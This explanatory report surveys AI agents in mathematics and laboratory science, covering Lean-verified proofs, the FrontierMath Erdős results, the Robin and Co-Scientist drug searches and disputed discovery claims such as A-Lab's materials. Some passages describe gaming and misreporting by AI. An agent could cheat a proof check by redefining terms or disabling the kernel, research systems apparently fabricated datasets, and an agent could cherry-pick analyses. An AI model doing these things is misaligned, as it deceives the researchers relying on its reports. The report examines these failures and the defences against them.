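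Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Adamczewski and Bloom give an example from the work of Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. One of the nine involved the density of a set, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. If that share never settles as one counts higher, density can be defined in several ways. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and the question is still open under a third. The agent's proofs were all valid, but a mathematician still had to decide which version Erdős had meant.

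An agent that can edit files could cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, adding the desired conclusion as an axiom, or switching off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator requires the statement and every definition behind it to be identical to a trusted copy, and permits only Lean's three standard axioms. It then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel on a separate system that the agent can't reach. A mathematician still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and its isolated environment. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that Lean surely has bugs, but expects wrongly accepted proofs to be extremely rare.

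Formal proofs take a lot of work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof is 18 pages long, and a later Lean version is 1.2 million lines. The written proof cites a deep theorem from the literature, which had to be proved from scratch in the Lean version because Lean's library didn't yet contain it.

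### A test on 68 open problems

AI companies have announced many mathematical results, but they usually don't report their failures, their costs or how much humans helped. Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, designed FrontierMath Erdős to supply that information. Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. From 652 that were still open in August 2026, he picked 68 conjectures that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, and one of those seven is to determine how closely the size of the largest Sidon set between 1 and N follows √N as N grows.

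Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean with no human guidance or internet access, though it could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

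At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, which is cheap for a problem that experts have worked on for decades. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different harness settings. These attempts don't count towards the score, but they raised the number of solved conjectures to five.

| What the conjecture is about | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
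|---|---|---|---|
| How large numbers must be if every subset has a different sum | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Networks that need infinitely many colours but look almost two-coloured in every small part | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| How many primes must divide the product of all pairwise sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Whether a network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
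| Growth rates of networks that avoid a chosen pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the two conjectures from the scored run every time, so those successes weren't just luck. Solving the other three depended more on chance or a larger budget. Adamczewski and Bloom also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, and none succeeded. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. Repeated attempts seem to help with a few problems that Astra can barely solve, but hardly at all with the rest.

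The score probably understates what the models can do, since a model may find a correct argument but use up its budget while translating it into Lean. The score also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through a single release from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In that release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of separate discoveries is much smaller than 722. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results came from one fixed procedure that used computing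 power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9%, isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish and a family doesn't correspond to a single problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the company also didn't release its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much the wording helped.

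How far to trust a result depends mainly on whether it has a Lean proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have one. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 results are formalised and 216 exist only as text.

The formalised results are very unlikely to contain errors of logic, but experts still need to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, that the result is new, and that it matters. For the other results, someone also has to check the argument line by line, and OpenAI warns that some may contain errors. One day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen more. The correction was quick and open, but it suggests that the company hadn't checked every manuscript thoroughly before publishing.

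The most ambitious claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central assumption in the theory of how hard it is to find approximate solutions to problems. The claims are difficult to check because there are so many and only a few specialists can judge each one. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish the collection. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that this group has not endorsed the results. The group has asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models that other mathematicians can't use.

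### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving smoothly. The alternative is a blowup, in which the equations give infinite speed after a finite time.

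On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write the Lean version. The proof relies on an outside force pushing the fluid, which the official problem allows.

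The claim has stood up well so far. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it hasn't formally accepted the solution. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that Clay requires a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

However, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the Lean proof and the written paper don't match, a finding published on 6 October by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean hasn't checked the argument in the 166-page paper.

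Few people have managed to work through the proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the result but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could advance the field. Mathematicians normally learn from a proof why something is true and use that explanation to attack other problems, but Lean can certify a result without providing an explanation.

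Mathematicians have faced the same gap with two other Millennium problems. On 10 November, five physicists said they were satisfied with an OpenAI model's proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean addressed the right question. But Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hasn't released.

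On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean that he and Claude had produced as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the group that supports its library certified both the formal statement and the proof. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of it. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, in Hindustan Times, quotes him as warning that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

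Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. That would be a stronger result than OpenAI's, because the fluid would break down through its own motion. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that the two hadn't released when Hindustan Times reported on the paper, so nobody outside the team could fully check the claim.

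## Testing hypotheses in the laboratory

Biological hypotheses have to be tested by experiment, because no program can check them the way Lean checks a proof. To find out whether a drug protects cells, somebody has to grow the cells, add the drug and measure what happens. That takes days and uses up materials, so a laboratory can test only a small share of the ideas an agent can produce. Because measurements also vary from one dish to the next, researchers repeat each test and compare the result with a control, a batch of cells that gets the same treatment without the drug. Even a clear result supports only a narrow claim, because a drug that works on cells in a dish may not help a patient.

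### A search for an eye treatment

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name built by FutureHouse, a non-profit AI laboratory in San Francisco. *Nature* published a later version of the work in May 2026. The system starts from the name of a disease, in this case dry age-related macular degeneration, the main cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. It relies on three other agents: Crow writes short literature reviews, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses data.

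Robin used 151 papers to list ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, along with a way to test drugs against each one in cells. A language model compared these proposals in pairs, and Robin pursued the overall winner. The winning proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. RPE cells do this less well in people with the disease, so Robin proposed looking for a drug that makes them swallow more. It then reviewed about 400 more papers, suggested 30 drugs and ranked them.

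Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, and the language model judged 300 of them, chosen at random. Robin then gave each drug a strength *s* that fitted the outcomes as well as possible, assuming that drug *i* beats drug *j* with probability

*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten also appeared in the top ten of human experts, more than twice what random picks would give. Some of this agreement came from the model's instructions, which the team had written using experts' choices. The experts could also be wrong about which drugs work.

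People did all the bench work and made some of the decisions. They tested the top five candidates and took the doses from the literature. Robin had proposed feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, because these were available. Experts also had to write careful instructions for Finch. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) claim in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven", which leaves out these contributions.

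For each test, the team grew a standard line of human RPE cells into a full layer and left it for seven days. They added a drug, waited an hour, added the beads and waited three more hours. A machine then measured the glow of each cell. The control cells got only DMSO, the solvent that carried the drugs.

In the first round, the compound Y-27632 made the cells swallow more beads. Robin suggested measuring how the compound changes gene activity, and Finch found a threefold rise in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Robin also proposed a second round of drugs. The team tested ten, and ripasudil worked best. It blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, and Japan has approved it for glaucoma, another eye disease.

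The measured effect of ripasudil depends on the analysis. In the 2025 preprint, Finch found that it increased swallowing 7.5-fold over the control, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. An analyst first has to exclude debris, clumps and dead cells, and no single set of cutoffs is correct. Finch can reach different results from identical data, so Robin can run ten analyses and look for a consensus. The one difference in method that the preprint mentions, a correction for background glow, was too small to account for the gap. According to *Put the lab in the loop*, Robin's figure had fallen to 1.89-fold by the time of the *Nature* paper, close to the human figure. When an agent learns from its own experiments, a fourfold error in analysis could easily send the next round in the wrong direction.

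The team also used 100 micromoles per litre of ripasudil but only 20 of Y-27632, so the experiment doesn't show that ripasudil is the stronger drug. Ghareeb and colleagues agree that a proper comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

These results are still far from a treatment. The *Nature* version adds a test in primary human RPE cells, which are closer to a real eye than a laboratory cell line, but nobody has tested ripasudil on patients with the disease. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that Robin's developers want further validation before calling ripasudil a viable treatment. For comparison, *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) mentions that TNIK, a drug target identified by an earlier AI system, has led to Phase 2 trials in patients. Ripasudil does have a head start,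 because doctors already use it in the eye.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready for testing for a broader discovery. The Robin preprint encourages this mistake by calling ripasudil "a novel treatment" in its abstract, based on an experiment in which cells swallowed beads. The novelty is also narrower than that phrase suggests, since *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* had already studied the drug in the same cell type.

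### Tournaments between hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that focuses more on improving hypotheses before anyone tests them. *Nature* also published this work in May 2026. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, papers or ideas. One agent writes hypotheses, another reviews them using web search, and a third ranks them. A fourth rewrites the best ones, for example by combining two or simplifying one. Others group similar hypotheses and pass recurring criticisms back to the rest of the system.

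The ranking uses Elo ratings, which chess players will recognise. In each match, a language model simulates a scientific debate about two hypotheses and picks a winner. In the standard Elo system, a hypothesis with rating *R*ₐ beats one with rating *R*ᵦ with probability

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected chance of winning, *E*, of 76%. Its rating rises in proportion to 1 − *E* if it wins and falls in proportion to *E* if it loses, so an upset moves the ratings more than an expected result. Robin uses the same model of winning and losing, written on a different scale. Updating after every match suits Co-Scientist because new hypotheses keep entering the tournament.

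Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, and Gottweis and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. But language models both wrote and judged the hypotheses, so the ratings could have risen partly because the hypotheses became more persuasive. In a small blind test on 11 goals, experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the overall average of 2.5.

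Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed its 30 top-ranked suggestions and picked five to test on cancer cells. Three of the five reduced the cells' survival. The team then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and experts picked three of these. Only one, KIRA6, had much effect.

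The usual measure of potency is the concentration that halves cell survival or growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect. For KIRA6, this concentration was 10 nanomoles per litre in one leukaemia line, KG-1a, and 180 in a control line of non-leukaemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold difference because a useful cancer drug has to harm cancer cells at doses that spare healthy ones. However, the concentrations for the other three leukaemia lines were 144, 870 and 1,750. KIRA6 was therefore less potent in two of the four leukaemia lines than in the control cells, and a patient whose cancer resembled those two lines would probably suffer the side effects without the benefit.

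Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. The team tested them for synergy, meaning that the drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict. Five combinations were synergistic in one leukaemia cell line and three in another, but only two in both.

These success rates are hard to interpret without a comparison. Many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish, and experts chose which suggestions to test. Drugs picked by specialists alone, or at random from the same list, might have done nearly as well.

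Binimetinib shows how far such results are from a treatment. It was one of the three successful drugs in the first group, and in three of the leukaemia lines it worked at concentrations as low as 2 nanomoles per litre, with a much weaker effect on the control cells. But doctors had already tried it in a Phase 2 trial, where it had limited effect in patients with relapsed or resistant leukaemia. Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier, to patients who haven't had other treatment. That may be reasonable, but the cell tests can't show whether it would work, because they would have looked just as promising before the Phase 2 trial.

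Researchers used Co-Scientist to look for new drug targets for liver scarring among the proteins that control which genes are active. Experts selected three of its top suggestions and tested drugs that act on them in organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the tissue. One was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Gottweis and colleagues report that the effects were statistically significant, but don't say how large they were. An organoid is more realistic than a single layer of cells, but it has no blood supply or immune system. A drug for a long-term liver disease also has to be safe enough to take for years.

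### Robots test predictions about yeast

In Robin and Co-Scientist, language models propose the hypotheses and people do the experiments. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden in which a logic program produces the hypotheses, because language models are unreliable at formal logic. Language models design the experiments, and robots do most of the laboratory work. The team includes Ross King, who built the robot scientist Adam.

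The input is a database of about 60,000 recorded relationships between yeast genes, traits and chemicals. The logic program searches it for patterns, such as a group of strains that all tolerate lithium poorly. A statistical model then links each pattern to amino acid levels in thousands of yeast strains, each missing one gene. For example, strains that tolerate lithium poorly tended to contain less arginine, which suggests that adding arginine would help yeast survive lithium. The system generated 1,933 such hypotheses.

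For several amino acids, the system selected the hypothesis with the strongest statistical link. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote several versions of an experimental plan, a second GPT-4o agent chose the best, and a third converted it into a file the machines could follow. Robots filled the plates, grew the yeast for 20 hours while measuring its growth, and prepared the cells for chemical analysis. People mixed the stock solutions, moved some plates and files between machines, and reviewed every plan for safety.

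Each experiment included yeast without the added substance and yeast without the chemical stress. It also had a negative control, an amino acid that the statistical model had not linked to the trait. If the negative control had the same effect, the yeast might just have been responding to extra nutrients.

| Substance added | Source of stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect | Specific to the substance? |
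|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear effect | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect | No |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
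| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear effect | No |

The system predicted the direction correctly in three of the six cases with a clear effect, no better than chance. Six cases are too few to show that the method has no predictive value, but they give little reason to trust the other 1,900 or so hypotheses.

The best-supported result is that arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53%. Each additional millimole of arginine per litre reduced it by another 19% beyond what the two substances did separately, which compounds to about 65% at 5 millimoles per litre. The negative control, alanine, caused a 32% reduction at that dose, so about half of the effect may not be specific to arginine. Chemical analysis confirmed that arginine had built up inside the cells, as the hypothesis required. In the spermine experiment, the prediction came true, but probably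 for a different reason, because glutamate didn't clearly build up.

The negative control was even more important with formic acid. Glutamate increased growth by 9.5% per millimole, which could have been mistaken for a discovery, but alanine, the control, increased it by 486% at 10 millimoles and nearly cancelled out the acid's effect.

The system used data from the formic acid experiment to predict that aminoadipate would help, and in the next experiment growth rose 7% per millimole. This is the only case in which the system completed a second round. The gain is uncertain because each substance is highly toxic to yeast on its own, and growth may already have been close to its minimum. The last prediction in the table did not need a new experiment because the database already held the measurements from an earlier control.

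The team wanted to learn how yeast works and to keep a complete record, including the failures. It wasn't looking for a treatment, and none of these findings is close to one. At one experiment a day, testing all 1,933 hypotheses would take more than five years.

### A language model in charge of repeated rounds

A larger automated laboratory can test far more. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a preprint by researchers at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, describes a project to make protein more cheaply. The project used cell-free protein synthesis, which relies on machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures and interpreted the results, while Ginkgo's robots mixed the liquids, kept them warm and measured the protein produced. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, according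 to AiNews' *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40% in Autonomous Lab Collaboration*.

By the end, the materials for a gram of the test protein cost $422, 40% less than the earlier record of $698 that SynBioBeta cites. The amount of protein per litre also rose by 27%. The test protein glows green, so the robots could measure the yield from its brightness. The laboratory could therefore give every candidate a clear score, much as AlphaEvolve's scorer does, but most questions about disease have no such score.

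R&D World reports that the project took six months, or about a month per round. Robots let GPT-5 test thousands of mixtures at once, but it could learn from the results only a few times, whereas AlphaEvolve can use each score as soon as it arrives.

It is also unclear how much GPT-5 contributed. With 36,000 attempts, a standard optimisation program might have found a similar saving. Comparing the result with the earlier record doesn't test this, because the record came from a different project. A fair test would give both methods the same robots and the same number of mixtures. The result also covers only one standard protein, and a mixture tuned for it may work less well for others.

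Automated laboratories can also be limited by instruments that record too little. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes new materials by heating powders. Until now, its researchers have known what went into the furnace and what came out, but not which reactions happened in between. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a new furnace that will track those reactions as they happen. An agent could then see where a failed recipe went wrong, which would make each slow experiment more useful.

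### How much time the agents save

According to the *Nature* paper on Robin, as quoted by Clinical Laboratory International (2026), the system took less than two hours to do intellectual work that would take people 872 to 937 hours. This speed-up of more than 400 times doesn't include the bench work. If the bench work takes as long as the intellectual work would take people, the whole project gets at most twice as fast, by the formula for partial speed-ups given earlier.

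The 900-hour estimate is also probably too high. *Robin Integrates 550 Papers in 30 min, Closing the AI-Driven Research Loop*, by HyperAI Super Neural, attributes more than 800 of those hours to reading 551 papers, or about an hour and a half per paper. A specialist would already know some of these papers and skip most of the others after reading the abstract. If she read 60 closely, the thinking would take roughly 200 hours in total. The table gives the speed-up of the whole project under both estimates, assuming Robin's part takes two hours.

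| Bench work | If the thinking takes people 900 hours | If it takes people 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 450 hours | 3.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 900 hours | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| 1,800 hours | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |

There is no published figure for Robin's bench hours to put into this table, but the preprint describes some of the waiting. The cells needed seven undisturbed days before each swallowing test, and the second round couldn't start until the team had results from the first. Rodriques and colleagues say they took two and a half months to go from the idea for Robin to submitting the preprint. That is fast for biology, since it includes building the system, but Robin's two hours were a tiny part of it.

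Hours of work and calendar time can also differ a lot. A researcher can do other things while cells grow, so an agent that takes over the reading may free up more of her time than the table suggests. She could use that time to run more projects at once, if the laboratory has room for them. Robin's developers have already generated hypotheses for ten more diseases, and each hypothesis needs to be tested at the bench.

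Developers disagree about what holds biology back. Ghareeb and colleagues argue that drug development is limited by how fast experts can make sense of the literature. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that much of life science is limited by how quickly a laboratory can run an experiment and use the result to plan the next one. OpenAI's view fits these projects better. Robin, Co-Scientist and the Chalmers system all used language models from early 2025 or before, and newer models would probably write better hypotheses, but they would not make the cells grow faster. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, doubts the time savings claimed for both Robin and Co-Scientist, and notes that AI's effect has not yet appeared in productivity statistics.

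Agents could still save a lot of laboratory time by choosing better experiments. If an agent's suggestions succeeded twice as often as an expert's, a laboratory would need half as many tests for each success. Researchers could compare their success rates by having an agent and a group of experts each pick 20 drugs for the same disease, then testing all 40 without telling the laboratory staff who picked which.

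## Checking whether a claimed discovery is real

When an agent reports a discovery, the result may be false, someone may have already found it, or people may have contributed more than the announcement suggests. Each possibility needs its own check. For example, a laboratory can make exactly the material it reports and still be wrong that the material is new. A correct, new result is also weak evidence of an AI system's ability if a person had given the system the answer.

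### How many positive results are true

Suppose agents propose 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. A test detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time (this is the test's power) and gives a false positive for 5% of the false ones. Testing all 1,000 produces 40 true hits and about 48 false ones, so the share of hits that are true is

(0.8 × 50) / (0.8 × 50 + 0.05 × 950) ≈ 0.46

More than half of the positive results are wrong, even though the test is good. Testing the 88 hits again independently leaves 32 true and about 2 false, which raises the share that are true to 93%. The repeat takes only 88 tests, compared with 1,000 in the first round, but it wrongly rejects eight true hypotheses.

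The share depends heavily on how good the hypotheses were to begin with:

| True hypotheses per 1,000 | Share of hits that are true | Share after one independent repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 72% |
| 50 | 46% | 93% |
| 200 | 80% | 98% |

An agent that makes ideas easier to generate could make positive results less trustworthy if the extra ideas are less likely to be correct than the ones people would have tested.

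The repeat helps this much only if it is independent of the first test. Suppose a bug in the analysis code caused half of the 48 false hits, and the second test uses the same code. Those 24 will pass again, along with about one of the others, leaving about 25 false results and 32 true ones. The share of true results is then 56%, only a little higher than before the repeat.

The 5% figure also holds only if the agent runs one analysis per hypothesis. An agent that tries ten independent analyses and reports the best one has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding a significant result in pure noise. With 950 false hypotheses, that would give about 380 false hits against at most 50 true ones. Running ten analyses takes an agent minutes, and a reader who sees only the final paper can't tell that the agent ran them.

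### What experts found in Kosmos's reports

Kosmos is a research agent from Edison Scientific, a commercial spin-off of FutureHouse, which built Robin. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers before it writes three or four reports. Every statement in a report cites either a paper or the code that produced it.

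The team asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The experts didn't see Kosmos's code or citations, and had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They confirmed 79.4% of the statements, but the rate varied a lot by type.

| Type of statement | Share confirmed | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
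| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The interpretations matter most, because they are where a report claims a discovery. There are only 19 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. Some of the "refuted" statements may also be defensible, since analysts can get different answers from the same data, as happened with Robin's measurements of ripasudil.

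In one run, Kosmos analyzed measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled into a protective, hibernation-like state. It found nearly the same chemical changes as the scientists who had collected the data. It then concluded, without enough evidence, that the brain cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. Telling recycling from new production requires measuring rates over time, and the dataset contained only the amount of each chemical at one moment. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the conclusion isn't definitive.

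### Agents that audit other agents

Checking a statement against the evidence is much harder when the evidence is invented. Undark describes a test in which Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues gave two research systems a deliberately noisy dataset. One of them, the later version of The AI Scientist, reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%, which the noise made impossible. Both systems seem to have sometimes made up a dataset, analyzed it, and written in the paper that they had used the original. Shah wants journals and conferences to examine the logs and code behind AI-generated papers as well as the text.

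The benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences, with internet access and no time limit. GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 submissions four times, with access to the agent's whole working directory. It first assessed research integrity, for example whether the numbers in the paper matched recorded outputs and whether the described method matched the code. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), only 21 submissions passed this stage, and none of them also passed the later checks for completeness and scientific quality. A single failed criterion fails the whole stage, so many of the 114 failures may be fairly minor. The grader is also an AI model and can make mistakes.

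AI auditors seem good at the narrower job of comparing a claim with a full record. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested this with 50 claims from a research agent that saves its work at every stage, 25 of them altered to make the results look better. An auditing agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol found the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965. F1 combines the share of altered claims the auditor catches with the share of its accusations that are correct. Catching 24 of the 25 with one false alarm would give 0.96.

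The researchers planted these errors, and the original record contradicted each one. An audit like this wouldn't catch an agent that faithfully reports a badly designed experiment, such as the one in which Trehan and Chopra's agent trained a rival method with rewards of zero. Such an audit removes one source of false claims but doesn't solve the statistical problem.

### The new materials from A-Lab

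In November 2023, a paper in *Nature* reported that A-Lab, the automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how each product scattered X-rays, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared this pattern with the one expected for the target to determine whether the synthesis had worked, and changed the recipe if it hadn't.

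In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined all of A-Lab's claimed successes, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that it had made no new materials. In their view, the software had misidentified most of the products, and the rest were already known. Other researchers had published three of those known compounds after the prediction team copied its database of existing materials but before the A-Lab paper appeared.

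Most of the disagreement is about disorder. In an ordered crystal with two metals, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the metals share positions at random. The A-Lab team had picked targets marked as theoretical in a database of calculated materials, which doesn't contain disordered compounds. A target could therefore look new when chemists already knew its disordered version. Leeman and colleagues think this explains about two thirds of the claimed successes. Chemists can often use X-rays to distinguish ordered crystals from disordered ones, but this may fail when the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, because they then scatter X-rays almost identically.

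They also object that A-Lab's software looked for evidence that the target was present, whereas a claim of novelty requires ruling out everything else the sample could be. A chemist who mixes three elements to make a compound of all three should check whether the pattern also fits leftover ingredients, compounds of any two of the elements, or a known compound of all three in other proportions. If a mixture of known substances explains the pattern, she has no reason to claim a new one.

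The A-Lab team corrected the paper in 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data and re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand. Reviewers checked the new analysis, which supported the platform's conclusion for 36 of the remaining 40 successes and was inconclusive for four. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets.

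In the correction, the A-Lab team gives up the claim that made the paper famous but doesn't accept that most of the products were misidentified, so the two groups still disagree about what A-Lab made. The work is still evidence that a robot laboratory can run a long series of syntheses and adjust its own recipes, which is useful but much less than 41 discoveries.

Similar doubts apply to predicted materials that nobody has tried to make in a laboratory. Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted up to 2.2 million stable crystals, but Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates were at once new, credible and useful, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*. MatterGen, a model that proposes new materials, "predicts compounds from the training dataset", according to the title of a 2026 paper cited in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*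 (2026).

### Who discovered the enzymes

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. The company said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

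Anthropic's scientists gave AI agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and had them search for more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents then spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, found more than 200,000 genes for enzymes of this type, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase and a gene for an unknown protein. People did the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists haven't reviewed the preprint.

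Anthropic's claim of novelty was narrower than its headline. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, but said Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), republished from the New York Times, reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group has studied them for four years without publishing. He is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He says the group recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement.

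Mestre also says he had told Claude about them. He used it for code, manuscripts and administrative work, and shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. The New York Times reviewed messages and other material that seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research. Mestre noticed that Claude's agents had used data from the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed a year earlier, and he doubts that they could have found such rare systems so quickly without help. He is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on his unpublished work, but says he can't be sure and that "coincidences happen".

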